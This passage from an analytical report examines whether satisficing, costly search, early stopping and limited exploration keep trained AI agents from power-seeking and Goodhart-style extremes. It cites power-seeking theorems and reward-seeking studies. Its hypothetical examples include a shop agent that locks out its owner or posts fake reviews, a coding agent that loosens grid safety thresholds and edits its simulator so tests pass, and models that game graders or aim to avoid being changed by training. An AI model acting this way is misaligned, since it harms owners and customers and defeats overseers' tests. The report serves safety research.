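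They illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man, in which the player runs through a maze and avoids ghosts. In their simplified version, turning left means death and turning right leads to a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, and there are six ways to assign these numbers. A maximizer turns right in the four assignments where a fruit is worth 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random among the outcomes that reach it. The probabilities of survival for these rules, and for two odder ones, are:

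| Rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Minimizer (picks the worst outcome) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Random choice | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Each column for the value of death covers two of the six assignments. The satisficer favors survival in two assignments and is evenly split in the other four, so it never favors death. All four rules have the same average because shuffling the numbers treats the three outcomes alike, and the agent survives in two of them.

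The general theorem covers every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. If staying in play gives access to n copies of the outcomes available otherwise, then for any goal, at least n times as many of its reshuffled versions favor staying in play as favor the alternative. Turner and Tadepalli apply this to maximizers, minimizers, agents that take the best of several random draws, agents like the optimizer in the railway example, satisficers and quantilizers.

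Satisficing alone therefore does not rule out power-seeking. Armstrong's argument needed a satisficer to rewrite itself, but here it is enough that most acceptable outcomes require the agent to keep running. However, the theorem's satisficer is equally likely to choose any acceptable outcome, and its quantilizer starts from a distribution that treats every option alike. The theorem doesn't cover a satisficer that considers ordinary shopkeepers' plans first, or a quantilizer based on what shopkeepers do, because their choices depend on more than expected utility.

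In the theorem, "most" means most of the reshuffled versions of a goal, which assign the same values to different outcomes. If the original goal gives its highest value to a modest profit with the owner in charge, one reshuffled version gives that value to a locked-out owner and another to an empty shop. Developers choose rewards and examples to get particular behavior, so they don't pick from these versions at random. We can't infer from the theorem how likely a particular trained network is to seek power without a further argument that training selects goals almost indiscriminately.

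Clark therefore describes the result as a tendency across goals rather than a fact about any fixed agent. He cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who finds that randomly chosen desires create only biases, and does not find better than even odds that an agent with such desires will act to preserve itself. Clark also discusses Krakovna and Kramar, who considered only goals compatible with an agent's training and argued that the agent would still probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is closer to the case of trained networks, but it assumes that the network has acquired such a goal.

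The tendency also depends on what the agent values. Suppose that at the start of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible actions, and all of them are fatal except climbing down a ladder. An agent that values first actions regardless of what follows will choose a fatal one under most reshufflings of its values, because four of the five are fatal. An agent that values final outcomes will usually climb down, because surviving lets it reach more of them. So this result also relies on the assumption that agents care about outcomes.

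For trained systems, Turner and Tadepalli ask whether changing the reward can redirect the policy that training produces. DQN, an older algorithm, never learns to leave the game's first room, so changing the value of the game's items can't make it leave. An algorithm that explores well enough to reach a sword in another room will fetch it if the sword earns more reward than the key. They expect more capable training methods to be easier to redirect, and predict that advanced reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking policies for most settings of the reward. They label as speculation the claim that different rewards give a network different internal goals. Developers want agents they can direct to many tasks, but those tasks are a narrow selection from all possible goals, and most of them, like running a kitchenware shop, come with human examples of how to do them.

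## Stopping when further search costs more than it gains

The choice rules compared so far assume that the agent already knows its options. A real agent has to find them, which takes time and computing power. Bounded rationality, a field that Simon founded, studies decisions under such limits. A maximizing agent that takes these limits into account can have a good reason to stop searching when it finds a "good enough" option.

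### The price of deciding

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply this idea to human thinking. They define the best way to make a decision as the procedure, among those the mind can carry out, that maximizes the expected value of the result minus the expected cost of reaching it. The cost is an opportunity cost, since time and attention used for one decision are not available for the next.

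Suppose the shop's owner can spend six hours comparing every supplier of pans and save 40 euros, or spend ten minutes finding the first reasonable quote and save 30. If an hour of the owner's time is worth 20 euros, the full comparison loses 80 euros after subtracting the value of that time, while taking the first reasonable quote gains about 27.

Lieder and Griffiths describe a person who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. The person takes the second, whose payoffs all lie between $5.50 and $9.75, without looking at the other five. Lieder and Griffiths also cite a result by Caplin and colleagues that satisficing with an adjustable threshold is the best available strategy for certain problems in which information is costly.

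People rarely do this calculation. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, learning and cognitive development have already done most of it and left people with simple rules. So a rule can be a sensible trade-off between effort and benefit even if the people who follow it never weigh the two. Lieder and Griffiths add that it is too early to know how close people come to the best trade-off. For example, when people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, they gather more evidence than is optimal.

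### When to accept an offer

A standard problem from probability theory shows how the cost of searching sets a threshold. Each option has a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each look at a new option costs c. If the best option so far is worth v, the next one beats it with probability 1 − v, and when it does, the average improvement is (1 − v)/2. One more look therefore gains (1 − v)²/2 on average, which equals c at the threshold v = 1 − √(2c).

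*Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter on stopping problems, proves that if c is at most 1/2, the best rule is to accept the first option that reaches this level. The rule is the same whether or not the agent can go back to earlier options, because it would already have accepted any option worth going back to.

If each look has a cost c of 0.02, the agent accepts the first option worth at least 0.8, which takes 5 looks on average. The option it accepts is worth 0.9 on average, and the looks cost an average of 0.1 in total. If c falls to 0.0002, the acceptance level rises to 0.98, and the agent needs about 50 looks.

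This agent looks like a satisficer, but it is maximizing value minus search cost, and its threshold approaches the value of the best possible option as that cost falls. Other satisficers get their threshold from their goal. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) argues that satisficing is "not merely a cheaper approximation to optimization", and gives the example of an animal that needs enough food to survive the night. That animal could stop at the same point even if searching for food cost nothing. The paper also notes that the exploration of such agents does not settle down if the threshold is out of reach.

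The Goodhart argument depends a great deal on which kind of satisficer the shop's agent is. Suppose the agent cares only about profit, and the plans it can think of are equally likely to earn any amount from 10,000 to 20,000 euros. Every plan above 19,500 euros involves something the owner would forbid. If considering a plan costs 200 euros, the agent takes the first plan above 18,000 euros, and a quarter of the plans it accepts are ones the owner would forbid. If considering a plan costs 2 euros, the agent takes the first plan above 19,800 euros, so the owner would forbid every plan it accepts.

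Real plans are unlikely to be spread so evenly. *BEACON* (2025), which applies the same theory to sampling answers from language models, notes that the acceptance level is higher when very good options, though rare, turn up often enough to be worth waiting for. A few plans that are much more profitable than the rest would therefore give the agent a reason to keep looking.

### A softer rule

In the search problem, the agent either accepts an option or rejects it. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe a more gradual version. Their agent begins with a starting distribution, the probabilities with which it would choose each option without any deliberation. Deliberating moves probability toward better options, and the agent pays for how far it moves. It maximizes expected utility minus 1/β times that distance. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler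 divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.) The solution is:

probability of an option ∝ starting probability × e^(β × utility)

This is the formula Cross and colleagues used for the railway switches, with β in place of k. Here it follows from a limit on deliberation, and *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) calls β the "resource parameter". An agent with β = 0 acts on its starting distribution, and it becomes a maximizer as β grows without limit.

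Ortega and colleagues also give a search procedure that produces these probabilities. The agent draws an option from the starting distribution and accepts it with probability e^(β × (U − U*)), where U is the option's utility and U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. A larger β makes the agent more likely to reject options with utility below U*, so it inspects more options on average before accepting one.

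Consider again plan A and plan B, which locks the owner out, with the same 1,000 shopkeepers as the starting distribution. The utility is the probability of success, which is 0.97 for A and 0.999 for B. We assume that the 900 shopkeepers who choose neither plan pick plans that succeed half the time.

| β | Weaker plans | Plan A | Plan B | Average number of plans inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1 |
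| 10 | 7.5% | 91.2% | 1.2% | 12 |
| 100 | about 0% | 84.5% | 15.5% | 155 |
| 160 | about 0% | 49% | 51% | 511 |
| 300 | about 0% | 1.6% | 98.4% | 984 |

Most of the benefit comes from raising β from 0 to 10, which lifts the overall chance of success from 55% to 93% and requires inspecting 12 plans. Raising it to 300 takes the chance above 99%, but the agent inspects 80 times as many plans and nearly always locks the owner out. If inspecting each plan took noticeable time or effort, the agent would have little reason to go that far. This result depends on plan B being rare in the starting distribution. If both plans started with the same probability, plan B would be the more likely choice at every β above zero.

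### Do language models weigh the cost?

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes how an agent could explicitly calculate when to stop thinking. Each possible step of thinking has a value of computation, which is the improvement it is expected to bring to the decision minus its cost. The agent should act when no step has a positive value. This value is hard to estimate, partly because, as *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) points out, a step can also be useful for the later steps it makes possible.

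Ortega and colleagues point out that working out how much computation a decision needs itself takes computation, so an agent that tried to account for all of its computation would never finish. They add that an agent that simply runs out of resources looks, from outside, as if it had weighed whether to keep searching. If the shop's agent used up its computing allowance after twelve plans and submitted the best of them, the owner could easily think it had chosen to stop to save computation.

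A language model may stop because of a trade-off made outside the model. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) describes a separate program that samples answers from a model, scores them with a reward model and stops when another answer would cost more than it is expected to gain. This is the same calculation as in the search problem, except that the program has to learn the distribution of scores as it goes. On average, it matched the quality of a fixed number of samples with 15–35% fewer answers. The program decided when to stop, and the language model would have kept answering for as long as it was prompted.

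Users trade cost against accuracy when they choose a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that higher settings often raise the cost of thinking but improve accuracy only slightly. When GPT-5.5 answered hard science questions, thinking accounted for 76.7% of the cost of generated text at the "high" setting and 85.5% at the next setting up.

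Some models use a lot of computation on easy problems when nothing limits them. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) compared Microsoft's Phi-4 with a version trained to reason at length. Phi-4 got 78.9% of the problems right using about 379 tokens per answer, while the reasoning version got 72.2% right using about 6,066. Capping the reasoning version at 1,024 tokens, more than twice what Phi-4 used, cut its accuracy to 53.5%. The paper concludes that such models seem to rely on a large, fixed budget regardless of a problem's difficulty. An agent that weighed the cost of further computation would have stopped much earlier on basic arithmetic.

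Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, found more flexible behavior. They gave DeepSeek and Qwen models records of trials and asked which two variables determined the outcome. With few candidate variables, the models mostly tested every pair in turn. With more candidates, they shifted toward using each trial to eliminate pairs, which takes more bookkeeping but can shrink a long list quickly. The shift was weaker or nearly absent for logical rules under which a trial eliminates few pairs. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that models learn to save computation without being rewarded for it.

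Hu and colleagues' evidence doesn't seem to fully support that conclusion. They varied task difficulty but not the penalty for thinking longer, so they showed only that the models adapt their method to the problem. Their best statistical model explained only a modest part of the variation in which method the models chose. The models could also have learned to change methods from human text, in which people do the same. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the reasoning may reflect limits on how well a model keeps track of intermediate results.

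Developers can also train a system to stop sooner. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller that reads another model's reasoning as it is written and chooses whether to let it continue, make it more concise, skip ahead or conclude. The controller received the same penalty for every wrong answer and a larger reward for shorter correct answers, so it gained nothing by stopping early with a wrong answer. On one 7-billion-parameter model, it cut output length by 53% and raised accuracy by 4.7 points. The effect on accuracy was less consistent on a 32-billion-parameter model, where output became 46% shorter and average accuracy on four benchmarks went from 62.3% to 62.1%.

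This controller resembles the people that Lieder and Griffiths describe. Its training weighed correctness against length and left it with a habit of stopping at suitable places. Its input doesn't include the current price of computing, so if that price fell by 99%, the controller would keep stopping at the same places until someone retrained it. A system that calculated the trade-off would immediately search longer. Researchers could tell the two apart by changing the stated price of computing while keeping the problems the same.

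### If computing becomes cheap

An agent that settles for less than the best option only because computing is expensive should do so less as computing gets cheaper. In the search problem, a hundredfold drop in c raised the threshold from 0.8 to 0.98. In the shop, the same drop made an agent that had sometimes chosen forbidden plans choose them every time. A learned habit of stopping would last longer, but developers who can afford longer runs have less reason to penalize length, and they may train systems specifically to keep going.

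A longer search uses more computation and also makes users wait longer for results. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that the computation needed to generate reasoning grows faster than the reasoning's length, and finds problems for which the reasoning has to grow at least in proportion to the size of the input. Running searches in parallel would shorten the wait. Ortega and colleagues' agent can do this easily, because it can inspect many options at once and return any that it accepts.

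The attention of users is also scarce, which can make an agent search for longer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyzes an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either look for it or ask a busy person. The best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed and then ask. Under this policy, the agent asks at once if interrupting the person is a small burden and searches longer on its own if it is a large one.

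Risk is probably the most important of the remaining costs. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models an agent that incurs a cost for each further step, for handing the problem to a more reliable helper, and for a wrong answer. Suppose a mistake would cost the shop 1,000 euros, and asking the owner costs 5 euros and gives the right answer 99% of the time. Asking has an expected cost of 15 euros, while an agent that is 95% sure of its own answer faces an expected loss of 50 euros if it doesn't ask, so it should ask. Cheaper computing might let the agent become surer before it decides, but it would not reduce the cost of a mistake.

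These costs restrain an agent only if they are part of what it maximizes. Developers pay for computing, so they have a direct reason to limit it, but the harm from locking out the owner counts only if someone includes it. Suppose the shop's agent subtracts 2,000 euros from the value of any plan that the owner would forbid. At 2 euros per plan considered, it searches until it finds a permitted plan worth more than 19,300 euros, and it never accepts a forbidden one, however cheap searching becomes. If it subtracts only 100 euros, it still values the best forbidden plans above any permitted plan, and cheaper searching makes it more likely to choose a forbidden one.

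## What finite training and early stopping select for

Training is itself a search that developers eventually stop. The first two premises of the moderation objection rely on this, but whether stopping produces a moderate policy depends on what each update does.

### What one update does

Developers mostly use policy-gradient methods to train language-model agents on outcomes. After each attempt at a task, the algorithm computes the parameter change that would make the same actions more probable, then applies it in proportion to the reward. Most versions first subtract the average reward, so that above-average attempts become more probable and below-average ones less probable.

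The reward only sets the size and direction of each update to the policy. The policy doesn't receive the reward, and the update strengthens whatever produced it without adding a goal of getting more.

Suppose developers train the shop's agent in a simulated shop that scores each month between 0 and 1. A modest plan scores 0.9, and the same plan with fake reviews scores 1.0. At the start, the policy chooses the fake reviews with a probability p of 1%. A single parameter θ sets this probability through the usual S-shaped function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the average update to θ is proportional to

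p(1 − p)Δ

which is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.001. At an even split between the plans it would be 0.025, some 25 times larger. The update is small because the algorithm learns about the fake reviews almost entirely from the one attempt in a hundred that uses them.

With a step size of 1, the probability takes about 510 average updates to rise from 1% to 2%. Over that time the average score goes from 0.901 to 0.902, and developers watching it could reasonably conclude that training had finished. The policy reaches an even split after about 570 more updates, and the fake reviews dominate after that. If the policy had started at 0.1%, reaching an even split would have taken about 10,000 updates.

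So a finite run can leave a policy on a good-enough plan for a long time. This policy isn't a satisficer, though. The developers stopped training at an acceptable level, but the policy itself has no threshold at 0.9, and more of the same training would move it to the fake reviews.

The plateau comes partly from the plain algorithm. Natural policy gradient methods divide each update by a measure of how strongly the parameters affect the policy, which cancels the factor p(1 − p). In this example they reach an even split after about 46 updates. After t updates, the policy follows the softer choice rule that Ortega and colleagues derived, with t in place of β, so stopping training early has the same effect here as limiting deliberation.

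Real networks also use shared weights for different plans, so an update that strengthens cheating in one task may strengthen a general habit of looking for what the grader counts. That habit can make the policy more likely to post fake reviews in a shop where it has never tried them.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, draws a broader conclusion from this mechanism. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward, and he doesn't expect reinforcement learning to produce one by default. In his example, a person presses a reward button whenever an AI puts trash in a bin. The computations that lead to each reward mostly recognize and grab trash, so training strengthens those. When the AI later understands what the button does, it has no habit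 of acting to get the button pressed. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would change the AI so that it no longer collects trash.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm ends up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner points out that they require conditions that fail in the real world. For example, an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

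He also answers the objection that training selects for high reward by noting that it selects equally for whatever goes with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people mostly don't pursue it.

This weakens one quick way of reaching the Goodhart argument's third premise, which is to infer that an AI pushes a number as high as it can because developers trained it on that number. But it is not evidence of moderation. An AI that cares about trash could go to extremes over trash, and an agent with a strong habit of raising profit might choose the 19,000-euro plan without any interest in reward.

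In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly and don't plan with a learned model of the world. He had also written that he had not yet analyzed training that starts from a pretrained language model. This is a large gap for this report, because a language model's pretraining text includes a great deal about rewards and graders.

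When language models began to cheat on coding tests, people asked Turner whether this refuted his view. He replied that finding unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers into a program, differs from pursuing the reward signal itself. He cited an Anthropic experiment in which a model nudged toward modifying its own reward function did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. He conceded that language models already have the concept of reward, so training could strengthen reasoning about it, and he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

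The reply seems right as a defense of the original thesis. It does little to answer the moderation objection, because fake reviews harm the shop's customers whether the agent was seeking reward or just had a habit of hitting the number.

Turner's critics mostly accept his account of the mechanism but dispute what it implies. In the comments on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a policy with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to score higher if it picks the actions it expects to be rewarded than if it tries to complete the task. He therefore expects training to favor the reward-focused policy over time. Lukas Finnveden added that reward usually differs at least slightly from any other reasonable goal. For instance, an agent that learns from human ratings can almost always do a little better by working out which action will earn the highest rating.

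Steven Byrnes replied that an agent might first come to care about the task and then avoid experiences that would change its goal. Other pressures in training could also outweigh a slightly higher score.

The two-plan example helps show how Christiano could be right about the direction of selection while Turner is right about where a finite run ends. A reward-focused way of thinking that scores only slightly better has a small Δ, and a Δ ten times smaller makes the plateau ten times longer. However, a general habit of working out what the grader wants raises reward in every task, and pretraining may make it fairly probable from the start. Both factors shorten the plateau.

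### Different motives, the same score

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, combined these views in 2025 in what they call the behavioral selection model. In this model, a motivation gains influence when the behavior it causes leads training to keep it. Several kinds of motivation can do equally well:

- The policy seeks reward, or something closely tied to it.
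- The policy has some other long-term goal and scores well so that training doesn't change it.
- The policy has a patchwork of habits and drives that together happen to score well.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains why training can't separate such cases. When the grader rewards the intended behavior, a model that does what its developers intend behaves identically to one that does what it believes the grader rewards. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

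Researchers took a model from late in a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They taught one copy that the grader rewards task completion and another that it rewards honesty, then gave both a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The first copy broke the promise 87% of the time, and the second 9% of the time. The grader's influence on the model's behavior also tended to grow over the training run.

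The 87% was close to the rate before any documents, so most of the effect came from the model becoming honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce policies that track the grader, at least in coding tasks and without safety training. However, Højmark and colleagues use a broader definition than Turner's, and a model can take the grader's preferences into account without preferring reward to a finished task.

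A model that seeks reward could also be a satisficer. If the grader only passes or fails each attempt, such a model could stop once it was fairly sure of passing. A reward-seeking maximizer would lock the owner out to be slightly surer of passing, as the bounded-utility maximizer would.

### A rule for stopping in time

Developers who can't tell which motivation they are strengthening might still be able to stop training before it does harm. The stopping method of Karwowski and colleagues first describes a policy as a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward. The proxy and the true reward each give a direction in which the frequencies could move, and the angle between the two directions measures how far the proxy is from the true reward.

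Suppose the developers know that the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is at most 30 degrees. A change in behavior within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction is then at most 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, so it can't lower the true reward. Training begins by heading almost straight toward the proxy. But an action's frequency can't fall below zero, so once the policy has given up an action entirely, training has to turn along that limit. Each turn takes training further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy reward rises less for the same amount of change in behavior. The early stopping rule is to stop training when this gain falls below its highest possible value times the sine of the maximum angle. The cutoff is half the highest value for 30 degrees and 17% of it for 10 degrees.

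In the shop, an agent might first drop wasteful habits, which raises profit and helps the owner. When no waste is left, it can raise profit further only by sacrificing something else, such as the shop's reputation.

In the simulations of Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented the fall in true reward every time, but it also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss is large because the rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle would start to fall, even though most of these possible rewards would have kept rising.

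The guarantee depends on the angle. If developers overestimate it, they only lose reward, but if they underestimate it, the policy can end up as bad as one trained without the rule. The simulations used small worlds, such as grids of at most 14 by 14 squares. For a language-model agent, developers would have to estimate the frequencies from sample runs, which takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results. They would also need an upper bound on the proxy's error. Expert judgment could supply that bound for some tasks, but it is hard to see how anyone would get one for an instruction like "run the shop well".

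*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance because they can't express the true goal mathematically. The paper starts from the fact that trained models almost never achieve the best possible score, because networks are finite, training data is only a sample, and developers stop optimization early. It treats these shortfalls as a further danger, though they seem to support the moderation objection, because they make a model differ from its objective in ways that nobody chose. This concern is fair, since a policy can miss the maximum and still be extreme in some respect that the objective never covered. The paper recommends stopping with a safety margin or restricting the model's capacity, but without an estimate of where the danger begins, nobody can tell whether a given margin is wide enough.

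### If the agent really maximizes

Marklund and colleagues analyze what happens when nothing restrains the agent. They count an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of the outcomes two robots would produce. The first has an untrained network and knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent and maximizes an arbitrary objective. It knows the world very well but not its designer's wishes, and it may rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

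In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The designers could rule out this trick once they knew of it, but there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand.

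The main theorem of Marklund and colleagues gives a lower bound on the information a safe proxy must contain about the designer's preferences. The bound is roughly the information needed to pick out an acceptable outcome, divided by the probability that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The division is needed because the agent may be unable to reach a given acceptable outcome, so the proxy must include alternatives. The researchers suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a proxy might need millions or billions of alternatives.

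The bound depends heavily on those estimates. Suppose 1% of outcomes are acceptable, the agent can reach any particular outcome one time in a million, and the threshold is a 50% chance of an acceptable result. The formula for the simplest case then requires about 2.3 million bits, less than a typical phone photo. This is a lower bound, so the real requirement could be higher. But the theorem alone implies that a safe proxy is impractical only if acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare or each one is far harder to reach than in this example.

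The theorem also assumes that:

- the designer fixes the objective in advance, and it judges only outcomes;
- the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another (a second version allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes);
- what the designer values is independent of what the agent can attain;
- the agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

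The last assumption matters most here because it is the claim in dispute. The theorem describes what a maximizer does with a poor objective, but gives no reason to think that training produces maximizers. It doesn't apply to a policy that followed the 0.9 plan throughout training.

A companion result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, covers an agent that maximizes the proxy but is penalized for moving away from the best behavior available to someone with no information. Its choices follow the same softer rule, with optimization pressure in place of β. Some proxy and some level of pressure do better than no pressure, however little information the proxy may contain, provided that some uninformed policies are better than others. The result shows only that such a combination exists. It doesn't identify the right amount of pressure or guarantee that a developer's actual proxy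 will work.

They also suggest letting the objective change while the agent works. The designer could give feedback on the agent's actions, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. The theorem would then not apply, because it assumes a fixed objective.

### Who chooses the stopping point

Today the developer chooses when to stop training, and may stop because the score has flattened, the budget has run out or a release is due. Stopping when the score flattens resembles the rule of Karwowski and colleagues, since both respond to shrinking gains. But their cutoff depends on how accurate the proxy is, while the developer's depends on what computing costs. If computing became ten times cheaper, the developer would have a reason to train for longer, even though the proxy would be no more accurate.

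Developers do have a commercial reason to prevent harm that is quick and visible. A shop agent that insulted customers would lose its developer business within days, and the developer would fix it. The developer has much less commercial reason to prevent harm that arrives late or falls on people who aren't customers.

Developers could also stop training because of a bad result on a safety test. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may score highly on such tests because it does what it thinks the graders want. Training against bad behavior may then only teach it what graders reward in that setting. Developers could repeat Højmark and colleagues' own measurement during a run and stop when the grader's influence grew too large, though a model that recognizes the test can change its behavior to get a good result. Højmark and colleagues also report that leading developers are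 still massively scaling up reinforcement learning, so stopping points seem to be moving later.

An outside body could set a limit instead, but *Take Goodhart Seriously* doesn't propose one, and a regulator would have the same trouble finding the breaking point. A company that adopted a cautious rule on its own would give up performance for protection its customers couldn't see.

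## Limited exploration and extreme strategies

In the simulated shop, the policy eventually switched to fake reviews because it had used them occasionally from the start. The third premise of the moderation objection is that a policy rarely tries anything more elaborate, so training has nothing extreme to strengthen. The protection this gives depends on how rare an extreme strategy is and how many attempts the policy makes.

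### The odds of finding a strategy

Suppose each attempt at a task has the same small probability p of using a particular strategy. The chance that the strategy turns up at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 100,000:

| Attempts | Chance that the strategy turns up |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

Real training runs can fall anywhere in this range. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on programming puzzles, by default with 16 attempts at each of 48 problems per training step. At that rate, 10,000 attempts take 13 steps and a million take about 1,300. A strategy with a one-in-a-billion probability per attempt would have a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million attempts, so limited exploration does protect against strategies that are rare enough.

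Limited exploration protects less well against extreme strategies as a group than against any single one. There may be a thousand ways to raise the shop's profit that the owner would forbid. If the policy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using each one in a given attempt, it uses one of them in about 1% of its attempts.

To be reinforced, a strategy also has to earn more reward than the alternatives when it turns up. A common training method takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that when every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, the success gets a weight of 3.9 and each failure −0.26,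 so one lucky attempt can change the policy noticeably.

The differences are also zero when every attempt passes. With a pass-or-fail reward, training therefore favors a forbidden trick only on problems where ordinary attempts sometimes fail. A graded reward such as simulated profit doesn't have this limit, because fake reviews earn more than a modest plan even when the modest plan does well.

Limited exploration also has a safety drawback, because training can't discourage actions the policy never tries. If the shop's agent never locked anyone out during training, it never received a penalty that would teach it to leave passwords alone. Its behavior when it first gets a real bank login then depends on habits it learned elsewhere.

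### How training narrows what a policy tries

The table assumes that p stays the same throughout training, but training moves probability toward rewarded behavior and away from other behavior. Researchers track this with entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). A policy that chooses evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and one that picks the first 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.06.

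*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps because of a feedback loop. Reinforcing the winning attempts concentrated the policy's probability, so it tried fewer alternatives, which left fewer alternatives to reinforce.

Such a loop can permanently prevent a policy from finding a strategy. Suppose the policy starts with a 1 in 100,000 chance of using the strategy on each attempt, and that chance halves every 1,000 attempts. The expected number of uses is then 0.01 in the first thousand attempts, 0.005 in the next thousand, and so on, for a total of 0.02. The policy therefore has about a 2% chance of ever using the strategy, even if training never stops.

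Some researchers have described a trade-off between exploration and performance. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to training runs, R = −a × e^H + b, where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) notes that, under this formula, the highest reward training can reach is b − a. At that point, entropy is zero and the policy no longer explores.

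Exploration need not run out in a successful run, so this formula is not a law. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that performance can rise without a lasting fall in entropy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and added an entropy bonus whenever entropy dropped below its level before training. Entropy fell at first, then recovered and hovered around its starting level. Accuracy on a hard mathematics competition kept rising and overtook that of an ordinary run, in which entropy collapsed and accuracy soon flattened.

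Developers therefore have a commercial reason to prevent the narrowing. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) treats early entropy collapse as a defect and reports that a stronger entropy bonus improved test results. Jin and colleagues also found that entropy fell less on prompts from outside the training subject, so a policy that explores little in mathematics may still try a wide range of actions in a kitchenware shop.

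### Does training go beyond the base model?

If a policy can learn only from what it tries, outcome-based reinforcement learning might never add new abilities to the base model (the model before this training). Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving both versions many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training adds new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead even when k is large.

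In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models were ahead on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. These are the results for one 7-billion-parameter model after 450 training steps:

| Problems | Version | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | Base | 9.9% | 67.2% |
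| Used in training | Trained | 42.5% | 64.3% |
| Held out | Base | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Held out | Trained | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On a 30-problem competition, a base model solved 23 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it solved in one benchmark and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also increased the randomness of a trained model's choices until its entropy matched the base model's, and it still did worse. They suggest that pretraining both guides exploration and limits it, because attempts that stray far from what the base model would write are mostly nonsense and get no reward.

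There is a theoretical reason to expect this. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyzes an idealized version of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is outcome-based training with an automatic check. This idealized training reweights the base policy exponentially, like the softer choice rule of Ortega and colleagues, so a strategy that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. But a language model gives almost no text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice a strategy is "outside" the base model if it is too rare to appear during training.

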